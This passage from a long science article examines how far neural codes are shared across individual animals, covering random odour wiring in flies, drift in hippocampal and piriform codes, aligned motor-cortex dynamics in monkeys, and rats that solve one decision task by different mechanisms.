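Only the part of wᵢ that lies in the plane containing x and y affects the two responses, and that part is equally likely to point in any direction. The cell responds to both odours only if this direction is within 90 degrees of both x and y, which leaves a wedge of π − θ radians. Averaging the product of the responses over this wedge gives the formula. W does not appear in the result, so all animals approach the same value.

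With a finite number of cells, each animal misses that value by a random amount. The typical error is the standard deviation of the product for one cell, divided by √n. For odours of length 1:

| Angle between odours | Value for infinitely many cells | Typical error, 100 cells | Typical error, 2,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.440 | 0.103 | 0.023 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.047 | 0.011 |

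With 2,000 cells, almost every animal would rank these three pairs of odours in the same order. The animals would share a similarity structure even though most cells in one animal would have no good one-to-one match in another.

Real Kenyon cells each receive excitation from about six glomeruli, whereas the cells in this model receive a mixture of positive and negative input from all of them. With the real wiring, the limit depends on more than lengths and angles, because glomeruli that connect to many Kenyon cells have more influence on it. Different flies still approach the same limit if the same rules generate their wiring, so it matters that Senge found similar numbers of connections across flies. The relative errors are also larger when few cells respond to each odour.

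The formula also applies to the first layer of an untrained artificial network, so two wide layers with different seeds have nearly the same similarity structure before either has learned anything. Agreement in similarity structure is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features, unless it exceeds the agreement between untrained networks.

### How closely real brains follow the random model

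Yang, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships*, imaged more than 85% of the Kenyon cells in a mushroom body while presenting up to 17 odours. About 5 to 13% of the cells responded to each odour. Using representational similarity analysis, the researchers found an average rank correlation of 0.76 between four flies, far above the value for shuffled data.

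When the cells of all four flies were pooled and grouped by tuning, every group contained cells from every fly. For example, each fly had cells that responded strongly to 2-heptanone, isoamyl acetate and pentyl acetate. A large random sample can therefore produce the same kinds of cells in every individual, even if an experimenter cannot predict what kind a given cell will be.

A model with random connections predicted the agreement between flies but only part of their shared structure. In the model, the relationships between odours in the Kenyon cells had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those in the receptor input, compared with only 0.48 in real flies. Using the measured connections from a real fly did not improve the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues concluded that the circuit has another source of structure, which many flies must share because the differences from the model remained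 in averages over flies.

This structure may reflect the fly's surroundings. In the receptors, the similarity of responses to two odours matched their chemical similarity better than how often the odours occur together in natural sources such as fruit. In the Kenyon cells, the correlation was stronger with shared natural sources (0.23) than with chemistry (0.07), but both were weak.

Another team also found a shared code, but concluded that random wiring could explain more of it. RIKEN's *flies can recognize groups of odors* describes how Hokto Kazama's group imaged all 2,000 Kenyon cells while presenting 15 odours and mixtures of them. The responses were similar across flies, and a model reproduced them. The Simons Foundation's *In Olfactory System, a Balance of Randomness and Order* (2020) describes the results as strikingly consistent with random connectivity.

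The piriform cortex is the mammalian counterpart of the mushroom body. It receives widely scattered fibres from the olfactory bulb, which in a mouse contains thousands of glomeruli. Piriform neurons also excite one another through a dense network, so learning could reshape the responses that the random inputs produce.

Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020), in *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space*, tested this with three sets of 22 odours. They could use the distances between odours in one mouse's cortex to identify an odour withheld from another mouse's data. The piriform cortex preserved many relationships from its input, as random wiring predicts, but changed others. The input fibres arranged odours mainly by carbon chain length, while the deeper layer of the cortex arranged them mainly by functional group, the part of a molecule that makes it, for example,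 an ester or a ketone.

Blocking the piriform neurons' output with tetanus toxin made the relationships between odours in the cortex more like those in the input. This is good evidence that connections within the cortex do much of the rearranging. Experience also affects these connections. After mice repeatedly smelled a mixture of short-chain aldehydes and ketones, the cortical responses to the two kinds of chemical became more alike. Two mice with different histories could therefore differ in similarity structure as well as in individual cells.

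### Learning from a random code

A random code is useful only if the rest of the brain can use it. Suppose an animal learns to respond to odour x by strengthening the connections from the cells x activates, in proportion to their activity. Its response to a new odour y is proportional to Kₙ(x, y). Two animals that learn about x will therefore generalise to y in much the same way, although they strengthen different connections.

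Schaffer and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument for the piriform cortex, using imaging and a mathematical model. Their question applies between the two hemispheres of one animal as well as between animals, because each hemisphere has its own random wiring. They found that random connections make responses to different odours less correlated but preserve enough correlation for generalisation. According to the Kavli Foundation's *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose*, Schaffer said that two individuals need only a little shared experience to agree about what they smell.

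In their model, telling odours apart and sorting them into categories required far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex contains, while generalising consistently could require all of them. The formula above shows why animals need so many cells to agree on small differences in similarity. If two new odours lie at 80 and 85 degrees from a familiar one, their similarities to it are 0.205 and 0.182. With 2,000 cells, each value has a typical error of 0.012 or 0.013, so some animals would rank the two odours in the wrong order. With 200,000 cells, the errors are ten times smaller and wrong rankings become very rare.

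Experience can make the two sides of one brain respond more alike than random wiring would. *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* reports that individual neurons in mice respond similarly to an odour whichever nostril it enters. In the paper's model, purely random connections could not produce this match, but Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, could. The same process could not align cells across two animals, because their brains are not connected.

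In flies, the mushroom body's output neurons respond to odours more similarly across individuals than the Kenyon cells that feed into them. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, found that this similarity arises because each output neuron adds up the activity of many Kenyon cells, and that it does not require learning. The chance differences between Kenyon cells partly cancel in the sum, as they do in Kₙ.

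Learning can make flies differ. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which output neurons varied less between flies with a mutation affecting learning. A fly can also learn what a cell's activity means entirely from experience. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* that even arbitrary patterns of input can serve as learned cues.

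### Where individual differences affect odour preference

Churgin and colleagues linked a fly's odour preference to its projection neurons, which come before the Kenyon cells and follow almost the same wiring plan in every fly. Although random wiring might seem the obvious cause of individual preferences, this is the best evidence so far, and it points to the projection neurons instead.

The Transmitter's *Escaping groupthink* reports that Benjamin de Bivort's group traced the difference to the synapses between receptor neurons and projection neurons. The researchers stained a protein at those synapses, and its density also predicted the preference. In a simulation based on the fly connectome, differences in the strength of these synapses produced the kind of activity that accompanied different preferences. De Bivort hypothesizes that the differences arise by chance during development.

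The random-wiring calculation suggests why small differences this early could matter. If two flies have the same glomerular activity x but different random wiring W, the similarities between odours are nearly the same in both flies. If x differs, the lengths of the activity vectors and the angles between them differ too, and adding more Kenyon cells won't remove the difference. Projection neurons also feed the lateral horn, so the difference could influence innate choices without passing through the mushroom body.

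However, the evidence in live flies is correlational. A direct test would be to alter those synapses in one fly and check whether its preference changed as predicted. The result also concerns untrained preferences, and variation in Kenyon cell wiring may matter more for what a fly learns.

Artificial agents can also develop individual ways of following a smell. The Transmitter describes unpublished work in which Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues trained agents to find food by tracking a virtual odour plume. When the agents knew the wind direction, they typically used similar strategies. When they had to infer it, one agent made wide loops and others relied on sharp turns. The agents were good at different parts of the task.

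### Place cells and remapping

An experimenter also cannot use a place cell's position in the hippocampus to predict where in a room the cell will fire. Two neighbouring cells may fire at opposite ends of the room.

Which place cells fire at which locations also changes within one animal. When a rat enters a different room, some place cells stop firing and others start. Cells that are active in both rooms usually fire at unrelated locations. Researchers call this global remapping. In rate remapping, a smaller change, such as a different wall colour in a familiar box, can alter how strongly cells fire while leaving their fields in place. By contrast, the firing fields of grid cells in the same module keep their positions relative to one another from room to room.

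Alme and colleagues (2014), in *Place cells in the hippocampus*, tested how independent a rat's maps of different rooms are. They recorded an average of about 30 active cells per rat across 11 rooms, which gave 55 pairs of rooms to compare for each animal. The maps were highly correlated when a rat returned to the same room but unrelated between different rooms. A few cells were active in many rooms, but at unrelated locations. If one rat's brain assigns its cells afresh in each room, we have little reason to expect two rats to make the same assignment in a shared room.

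Several properties of the map do recur. In every rat, place fields are small near the top of the hippocampus and larger towards the bottom. Fields also tend to gather around goals. In *Large environments reveal the statistical structure governing hippocampal representations*, Rich, Liaw and Lee (2014) recorded rats on an unfamiliar 48-metre track and found that each cell had its own propensity to form fields, which appeared at random along the track. Some cells had many fields, while many had few or none.

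Their statistical model has only two parameters. The number of fields in a cell follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the cell's propensity times the track length L. Propensities follow a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b. The share of cells with at least one field is therefore

1 − (1 + bL)^(−a).

When a is small, this share grows roughly with the logarithm of L, so a much longer track activates only moderately more cells. The rule determines how many cells are active but not which ones, so it can hold in animals with entirely different maps.

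The overlap between maps of nearby places can also be the same across animals, for the same reason as in the random odour code. Suppose all place fields are bell-shaped with width s, and their centres lie at random across a large area. The average product of the cells' activity at two positions a distance d apart, as a fraction of its value at d = 0, is

exp(−d² / 4s²).

If s is 10 cm, the overlap is 78% at a distance of 10 cm, 37% at 20 cm and 2% at 40 cm. These figures depend on the width of the fields, not on which cell has which field. Two animals with enough cells would therefore have the same similarity structure for places, apart from errors that again shrink as 1/√n.

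Two experiments show that this common structure is strong enough to use in real recordings. In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) mapped how activity patterns in a mouse's brain related to one another, without using the mouse's position. The resulting structure was similar across mice, so they could use one animal's data to decode another's behaviour.

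Chen, Manning and van der Meer (2021), in *Between-subject prediction reveals a shared representational geometry in the rodent hippocampus*, recorded hippocampal cells in rats running down the left and right arms of a T-shaped maze. They learned how left-arm and right-arm activity were related in one rat, then applied that relationship to another rat's left-arm activity. This predicted the second rat's right-arm activity better than several controls, including data altered to break the link between each cell's activity on the two arms. If each cell's fields on the two arms were independent, another rat's data should not have improved the prediction. The assignment of cells to places may therefore be less random than it looks.

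### How much one animal's code changes over weeks

Comparisons between animals need a baseline, because the cells in a single animal also change what they respond to over time. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Unlike remapping, it occurs without any obvious change in the surroundings or the task.

In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv and colleagues (2013) followed thousands of cells in mice that repeatedly explored a familiar environment. A different subset of cells formed the map each day, and the subsets from any two days overlapped by only about 15 to 25%. Cells in the overlap kept the same place fields, which was enough to preserve an accurate code for position over several weeks. The researchers measured calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. This method can miss weak activity, so some of the apparent turnover may come from cells that only became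 harder to detect.

In the piriform cortex, neurons' responses to odours change substantially over weeks. Schoonover et al. (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded the same neurons in mice over this timescale and trained a linear classifier to identify odours from the first day's activity. Its accuracy on later activity approached chance after 32 days.

A decoder's failure to transfer between two mice is therefore weak evidence of individuality if the same decoder would also fail on the first mouse a month later. A fair comparison would measure the difference between mice and the change within one mouse over the same interval. But drift need not change the relationships between odours. If the brain gradually replaced its random connections with new ones drawn by the same rules, every cell's tuning could change while Kₙ stayed nearly constant. Downstream neurons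 would still have to keep adjusting as the code changed.

Experience affects how fast the code drifts. Schoonover et al. found that daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift in responses to it, but the drift sped up again when the exposure stopped. Making an odour important to the mouse by pairing it with a shock did not stabilise the code.

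## Motor cortex activity during the same movement

Two monkeys that reach for the same target move their arms in much the same way, but no neuron in one monkey's motor cortex has a known counterpart in the other's. Their activity may still be similar, since the motor cortex is the cortex's main source of commands to the spinal cord. But a monkey has far more neurons than it needs to specify the path of a hand, so different brains could produce the same reach with different activity. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the activity is similar in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*. They compared the animals' latent dynamics, the kind of summary of joint activity that individual worms were found to share.

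### Reducing and aligning the recordings

Three macaques moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets evenly spaced around a circle. They had practised for months, and each monkey's hand paths were consistent, with mean correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 between trials. Electrodes in the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex recorded between 54 and 345 units per session. Most units were single neurons, but in one monkey each unit combined the spikes of several neurons near an electrode.

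The analysis had three steps:

1. For each reach, the researchers took the activity from 50 milliseconds before the movement began to 400 milliseconds after, divided it into 30-millisecond bins and smoothed it. With 15 reaches to each target, a session became a table with one row per unit and 1,800 columns.
2. Principal component analysis found the weighted sums of units that accounted for the most variance. The researchers kept the top ten, which captured about 60% of the variance, so each session became a table of ten curves.
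3. Canonical correlation analysis aligned two sessions from different monkeys, with reaches to the same target lined up. The summary score was the mean of the first four correlations.

Safaie and colleagues applied the same steps to several other sets of recordings:

| Recording | Animals | Sessions | Comparisons | Pairs of animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey motor cortex, eight targets | 3 | 21 | 126 | 3 |
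| Monkey motor cortex, planning a reach | 2 | 18 | 72 | 1 |
| Monkey motor cortex, random targets | 3 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Mouse motor cortex, pulling a joystick | 4 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Mouse striatum, pulling a joystick | 4 | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The 126 comparisons come from only three pairs of monkeys, so they are far from independent. Statistical tests that treat them as independent overstate how certain the results are.

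### How closely the animals matched

The researchers set a ceiling by aligning two random subsets of reaches from one session. They did this 1,000 times and took the 99th percentile of the correlations. This standard is demanding because it is close to the best match one animal achieved with itself, and because it excludes the day-to-day changes that affect every comparison between animals. The correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as this ceiling.

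They were also far above two lower controls. In one, the researchers shuffled the targets and aligned windows of activity from random moments in the session. In the other, they aligned random artificial data with the same covariances as the real recordings.

The researchers then tested whether the shared patterns carried information about movement. They trained a recurrent network to predict one monkey's hand position from its aligned activity, then applied this decoder to another monkey. It did almost as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same monkey, though the difference was statistically significant. Without alignment, decoders performed much worse across monkeys. The result hardly changed when the researchers used separate reaches for alignment, training and testing, so it did not depend on reusing the same data.

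Mice that reached for a joystick in one of two positions also had dynamics similar to one another's, but the correlations were lower than in monkeys and movements were harder to decode across animals. The mice also moved less consistently. Across both species, pairs of sessions with more similar movements had more similar neural activity.

The match was equally close in the striatum, a deeper structure that influences movement but does not connect directly to the spinal cord. Dynamics are therefore similar across animals even outside the area that sends the commands.

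Two of the monkeys had to wait for a signal before reaching, and their planning activity in the last 400 milliseconds before movement was also highly correlated. A simple classifier trained on one monkey could predict the second monkey's intended target nearly as well as one trained on the second monkey itself. Signals returning to the motor cortex from the moving arm could make two monkeys' activity more alike during a reach, but they can't explain the similarity while the arm is still.

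### Whether the match reflects only the task

A flexible alignment could recover only the structure of the task. Suppose each monkey's activity contains one signal proportional to the cosine of the target's angle and another proportional to its sine. Canonical correlation analysis would yield two perfect correlations from these signals, even if the rest of the monkeys' activity had nothing in common.

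Alignment also produces some agreement by chance. If two unrelated recordings each have m random patterns and N independent time points, the largest canonical correlation is about

2√[(m/N)(1 − m/N)],

provided that m is fairly large and N is at least 2m. With ten patterns, this is 0.15 for 1,800 points, 0.55 for 120 and 0.87 for 40. The monkey recordings had 1,800 bins, but neighbouring bins are similar after smoothing, and so are repeated reaches to one target. The number of independent points is therefore much smaller. Random windows share the smoothing but not the repetition, so they may understate chance agreement. The artificial data are a fairer control because they can preserve covariances across both time and targets.

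*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) shows how large the error can be, using twelve simulated subjects whose response patterns had a true agreement of 0.30. The measured agreement was 0.461 before alignment and 0.837 afterwards. The simulation used a different alignment method, so the size of the error does not carry over to the monkeys, but a rise in correlation after alignment is not enough to show that two brains share something.

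In one of several controls for this objection, Safaie and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over the whole reach, which left only the arrangement of the eight targets. These averages aligned well between monkeys, but applying the same alignment to the full recordings gave much lower correlations than before. The layout of the targets is therefore not enough to explain why the activity follows a similar course over time.

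The researchers also analysed a less orderly task, in which monkeys made sequences of four reaches to random locations. They paired reaches with similar starting points and directions across two monkeys, which gave up to 29 kinds of reach. The dynamics still matched, even with only about 20 neurons. Shuffling the kinds of reach reduced the match. Any rise and fall in activity common to all reaches would survive this shuffling, so at least part of the match was specific to the movement.

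Another control used recordings from *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018), in which monkeys performed various wrist movements and reach-to-grasp tasks. One monkey's activity during two related tasks matched much less well than the activity of two monkeys during the same task. Alignment therefore does not make every pair of recordings agree, even when both come from the same brain. But this control does not fully answer the objection, because activity would also match less well across tasks if alignment recovered only the structure of the task.

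Procrustes analysis, a stricter alignment method, gave largely similar results. It can rotate, reflect and rescale one animal's ten patterns as a whole, but it cannot stretch some of them more than others. Of the four invented animals at the start, it would match the rotated one to the reference, but not the distorted one. The similar results make it unlikely that the match depended on the extra freedom of canonical correlation analysis.

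These controls make it unlikely that the match is purely an artefact of alignment. It is harder to tell whether the monkeys share a way of generating movement or only a way of representing it, because shuffling the reaches and changing the task both lowered the match but also made the movements less similar. The planning result has the same limitation, since the two monkeys were preparing to reach for the same targets.

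### Networks that move alike with different dynamics

To test whether similar behaviour guarantees similar dynamics, Safaie and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 300 units to reproduce the monkeys' reaches. Standard networks minimised only L, the squared error in hand position. Constrained networks minimised

L + α(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²),

where c₁ to c₄ are the first four canonical correlations with a standard network. The number α sets how strongly training penalises any resemblance. The researchers trained ten networks of each type from different seeds.

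As α increased from 0 to 0.5, the networks' dynamics became less alike, but their reaches remained accurate and very similar. Similar behaviour is therefore not sufficient for similar dynamics. Safaie and colleagues also conclude that similar behaviour is necessary. The evidence for this comes from the animals, whose neural activity was less similar when their movements were less similar. The networks all behaved alike, so they can't be used to test this claim.

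Safaie and colleagues attribute the match between animals to shared circuitry. The genome cannot specify every synapse, but they suggest it contains rules for building circuits that give each brain similar dynamics. The networks offer some support, since those with more unusual dynamics also needed larger and more varied changes to their connections during training. But networks trained without the penalty were more alike, even though they shared no evolutionary history, only an architecture, a task and a rule for drawing the starting weights. Learning to make the same movements may therefore explain some of the similarity between monkeys too.

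Other recurrent networks diverge without any penalty. Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*, trained small networks to signal whether a stimulus appeared both before and after a delay. Different starting weights produced two kinds of solution. In one, separate groups of units specialised in each of two stimuli, while in the other the units responded to both. No continuous transformation, linear or nonlinear, can turn the dynamics of one solution into those of the other. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports structurally different solutions to one task, although one group of units kept much of its independence across training runs.

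Canonical correlation analysis could distinguish the two solutions that Gosztolai and colleagues found but, unlike their own method, it did not detect how each network's dynamics changed as the stimulus weakened. They suggest that linear alignment between animals has succeeded in cases where the trial average closely resembles single trials. Stereotyped reaches probably meet that condition better than most behaviour.

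Demands other than accuracy can determine which solution a network finds. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied networks that had to recall a stimulus. Solutions with economical connections tended to use slow, persistent activity, while those with economical activity relied on brief amplification. In these latter solutions, the activity patterns with the most variance were largely separate from those that drove the output. The monkey experiments used principal component analysis, which keeps the patterns with the most variance, so two animals could match closely in those patterns and still differ in the smaller ones that control the arm.

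### Prefrontal cortex during working memory

A reaching task leaves little room for different strategies, but a memory task can be solved in several ways that produce the same behavior. In *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks*, Lazar, Safaie and Gallego (2025) examined the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory. Macaques saw a cue, waited while the screen was blank, then chose the target that went with the cue. A monkey could remember the cue during the wait, or work out the target early and remember that instead.

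Prefrontal dynamics were less similar between monkeys than motor dynamics had been in earlier studies. The correlations were lower during the waiting period than when the cue appeared or when the monkeys chose a target. The match between monkeys also depended strongly on how well the researchers could decode the upcoming target, which varied from monkey to monkey. Lazar and colleagues suggest that some monkeys relied more on remembering the cue and others on anticipating the target. But better recordings could improve both the decoding and the match, so this relationship alone does not establish a difference in strategy.

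In a second analysis, Lazar, Safaie and Gallego sorted the monkeys' strategies into distinct groups (*Covert strategies determine the preservation of neural population dynamics across individuals*). When strategies were similar, the dynamics were more similar and decoding the target across animals worked better. But they inferred each strategy from the same neural activity, by tracking how it related to the past cue and the future choice, so some association between strategy and dynamics is built in. Independent evidence from behaviour would be stronger. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues provide some from two monkeys that performed a rule-based task (*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*), and more comes from rats that solve one decision task by different internal routes.

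Movement complicates comparisons between monkeys even when the task is mental. While waiting to choose a target, each monkey developed its own fidgets, which predicted which target it would choose. When Lazar and colleagues removed movement-related activity, the remaining dynamics matched less well between monkeys. Some of the similarity in prefrontal cortex may therefore come from movement rather than a shared way of remembering.

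### Decoding new animals without separate alignment

Safaie and colleagues had to align each new pair of sessions before a decoder could transfer. In *Neural Representational Consistency Emerges from Probabilistic Neural-Behavioral Representation Alignment*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) removed this step. They trained one network to convert neural activity into four numbers at each moment and another to do the same for hand movements, so that activity and the movement it accompanied received similar numbers. After training on two monkeys, they applied the networks unchanged to two others. The resulting representations of motor cortex activity had a mean correlation of 0.939 between the new monkeys, compared with 0.960 between trials within a session.

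Nobody fitted anything to the new monkeys, so the match can't be attributed to alignment. But the training rewarded the network for extracting whatever reflects the movement. The high correlation therefore shows that the movement-related part of the code transfers, but it is weak evidence about how similar the rest of the activity is.

Transfer also works in less constrained behaviour and between species. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* reports that researchers could decode categories of natural behaviour across rats. The Montreal AI institute Mila describes a comparison of motor cortex recordings from mice, monkeys and humans. Dynamics during movement were more similar across these species than between planning and moving in the same monkeys. The differences in behaviour appeared instead in the shape of the paths the activity followed.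 If so, animals that move differently can still share some of their dynamics, and whether similar behaviour is necessary for a match depends on which aspect of the dynamics one compares.

Recordings from monkeys can improve a decoder for a person. *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models* (2025) found that training first on monkey recordings helped a decoder identify individual characters from recordings of one participant who imagined writing them. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) confirmed this with another model. Accuracy was 97.73% with earlier training on monkeys and 95.34% without it, so the monkey data roughly halved the errors. But the decoder identified most characters without monkey data, so this is modest evidence for a code common to both species.

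The largest test so far involves decisions rather than reaching. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 139 mice that turned a wheel to move a pattern on a screen. Models trained on 126 of the mice had to decode behaviour, predict neural activity and identify brain regions in the other 13. In the standard procedure for decoding behaviour, each model adapted to a new mouse using the first part of that mouse's session. Models trained on other mice performed better than models trained on a single session, but the gains depended strongly on how closely the original training resembled the test. No method did well on all three tasks.

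## Rats that solve one task in different ways

Monkeys that make the same reach have similar activity in motor cortex, but a decision leaves more room for individual solutions because most of the computation is internal. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied one such decision in rats. They worked out which mechanisms could solve the task and predicted how differences in mechanism would affect a rat's choices. They then tested the prediction against behaviour and neural recordings, whereas Lazar and colleagues had inferred monkeys' memory strategies from neural activity alone.

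### Judging sounds by location or by pitch

On each trial, a rat held its nose in a central port and heard 1.3 seconds of very short tone pulses at about 40 per second. Each pulse came from a left or right speaker and had a low pitch (6.5 kHz) or a high one (14 kHz). A cue before the pulses indicated which of two contexts applied. In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side that played more pulses. In the pitch context, it had to turn right if more pulses were high and left if more were low. The same sequence could therefore require opposite responses in the two contexts.

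The context stayed the same for at least 30 trials and changed once the rat was choosing correctly about 80% of the time. The pulses came at random moments, but the experimenters knew exactly when each one occurred, so with enough trials they could estimate how a single pulse affected the rat's neurons and its eventual choice.

Most rats learned the task in two to five months with an automated training procedure. Pagan and colleagues show results for 20 trained rats, each with more than 120,000 trials. The rats based their choices mostly on the relevant feature and adjusted to a new context within four trials. The researchers also recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. Five had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, a region involved in deciding which way to turn, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing the frontal orienting fields in three rats made choices less accurate.

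Averaged over many trials, the rats' neural activity looked much like that of macaques that had judged either the motion or the colour of an image in an earlier experiment. In both species, the irrelevant feature still affected activity in the frontal cortex, so the brain had not simply blocked it before it got there.

### Three ways for context to change a decision

While the pulses played, the part of the neural activity that predicted the rat's choice moved along a nearly straight line, which Pagan and colleagues call the choice axis. Movement one way means growing evidence for turning right, and movement the other way for turning left. The axis had almost the same direction in both contexts, differing by 1.6 degrees on average.

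Between pulses, the brain has to keep its running total. The researchers therefore assumed that activity can rest at any point along the choice axis, and that activity pushed off the axis returns to it. This arrangement is called a line attractor. Near a resting point, the dynamics are approximately

dr/dt = Mr,

where r lists each neuron's activity relative to that point and M is a matrix. Any pattern of activity is a sum of components that each grow or decay separately, in proportion to exp(λt). For a line attractor, one component has λ = 0 and so persists. All the others decay. A pulse therefore has a lasting effect only through the persistent component, whose size is

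s · i,

the sum of the products of corresponding entries in two lists. The input vector i gives the immediate change that a pulse causes in each neuron. The selection vector s gives the lasting movement along the choice axis that results from a small push to each neuron. It depends on how the neurons in the region interact.

To solve the task, a pulse must move the activity further along the choice axis when its feature is relevant than when it is not. Let the subscripts R and I mark the relevant and irrelevant contexts, a bar the average of the two, and Δ the difference between them. Then

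s_R · i_R − s_I · i_I = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī.

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms cancel. The change in input, Δi, has a part parallel to the choice axis and a part at right angles to it, so the full difference is

s̄ · Δi∥ + s̄ · Δi⊥ + Δs · ī.

These terms are the three mechanisms:

- **Direct input modulation**, s̄ · Δi∥: context changes how far a pulse immediately moves the activity along the choice axis.
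- **Indirect input modulation**, s̄ · Δi⊥: context changes how far a pulse pushes the activity off the axis, and the push affects the choice only as the activity returns.
- **Selection vector modulation**, Δs · ī: a pulse may arrive in the same way in both contexts, but the region's own dynamics process it differently.

A change in the input could arise in sensory areas or in the pathways from them, while a change in the selection vector must occur in the decision-making region.

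The equation is an algebraic identity, so under these assumptions every network that solves the task must use some combination of the three mechanisms. It doesn't predict which combination a rat will use, and different circuits could produce the same combination. The assumptions can also fail. Another group found that the choice axis in monkeys' parietal cortex rotated between contexts, and Pagan and colleagues show that the equation needs a fourth term in such a case.

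### Two hypothetical rats with equal performance

Suppose two rats each have only two dimensions of neural activity. In the table, the first number in each pair is the component along the choice axis and the second is the component at right angles to it.

| | Rat 1 | Rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection vector, relevant context | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Selection vector, irrelevant context | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
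| Input vector, relevant context | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Input vector, irrelevant context | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.4) |
| Lasting effect of a relevant pulse | 1 | 1 |
| Lasting effect of an irrelevant pulse | 0 | 0 |
| Direct input modulation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Indirect input modulation | 0 | 0.2 |
| Selection vector modulation | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For rat 2, the average selection vector is (1, 0.5) and the change in input is (0.2, 0.4). Direct input modulation is therefore 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and indirect input modulation is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The selection vector changes by (0, 1) and the average input is (0.1, 0.6), so selection vector modulation is 0.6. The three terms add up to 1, as they do for rat 1.

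The rats differ in how quickly a relevant pulse reaches its full effect. If activity off the axis decays with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the pulse's effect after t milliseconds is 1 − 0.2 exp(−t/100) in rat 1 and 1 − 0.8 exp(−t/100) in rat 2. The effect starts at 0.8 in rat 1 and 0.2 in rat 2, reaches 0.93 and 0.71 after 100 milliseconds, and is above 0.99 in both after half a second.

If both rats decide as soon as the sounds end, rat 2 makes less use of the last few pulses than rat 1 does. Their scores would still be nearly the same, because over the whole 1.3 seconds the average relevant pulse has 98% of its full effect in rat 1 and 94% in rat 2. An experimenter could tell the rats apart by checking how much the last pulses influence their choices.

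### The predicted link between neurons and choices

Pagan and colleagues looked for this difference in real rats. For the neural measure, they estimated how a pulse moved activity along the choice axis in each context, subtracted one context's response from the other's, and fitted a straight line to the result over time. A flat line indicates mostly direct input modulation, and a rising line indicates more of the other two mechanisms.

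For the behavioural measure, they divided the 1.3 seconds into 50-millisecond bins and estimated how strongly the evidence in each bin influenced the rat's choice. They again subtracted one context from the other and fitted a line. If a pulse takes time to produce a difference between contexts, pulses near the end should produce a smaller one. A rising neural line should therefore go with a falling behavioural line.

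Both measures varied widely between rats, although all the rats performed well. Within each rat, the slope for location did not predict the slope for pitch, either in the neural data from seven rats or in the behavioural data from 18. A rat therefore doesn't have one characteristic way of selecting evidence, and a trait that affects the whole animal equally cannot fully explain the differences.

As predicted, the neural and behavioural slopes were linked, with a correlation of −0.73 across the seven rats and two features (p < 0.01). The researchers used pulses from the first half of the sounds for the neural measure and pulses from the second half for the behavioural one, so measurement noise alone is unlikely to have produced the correlation. This is good evidence that the differences between rats are real.

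The size of the correlation is uncertain. Even if the 14 data points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.33 to −0.91. The correlation was −0.71 for each feature separately, but with seven rats the p-value was only below 0.1. The recordings were also uneven, with 2,047 neurons from one rat and just 54 from another.

The slopes measure only how much a rat relies on direct input modulation. The other two mechanisms both act gradually, and Pagan and colleagues could not tell them apart in the recordings, so the rats may also differ in ways that these measures miss. Very fast interactions between neurons could also be mistaken for a change in the input, but speed varied smoothly between rats, which suggests that this did not happen in most of them.

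The rats' solutions may also change over time. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* cites experiments in which mice changed their decision strategy within a single session. Because Pagan and colleagues pooled many sessions for each rat, an apparent mixture of mechanisms in one rat could partly be an average over strategies it used at different times.

### Trained networks occupy one corner

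Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 recurrent networks, each with 100 units and different random starting weights, on a version of the task. They used standard gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. All the networks became accurate. The researchers then plotted each network's mixture of mechanisms in a triangle with one pure mechanism at each corner. The networks clustered near the corner for selection vector modulation.

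The earlier monkey study had also found selection vector modulation in trained networks and proposed it as the brain's likely mechanism. But its analysis could not have detected input modulation in those networks. Pagan and colleagues used a method that could, and the networks still favoured selection vector modulation.

Other solutions exist, because the researchers built them. In these networks, a unit's response to extra input follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The context signal shifts units along their curves, so the same pulse affects them differently in each context. If w lists the input weights and g lists the slopes of the units' curves, then

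i = w ⊙ g,

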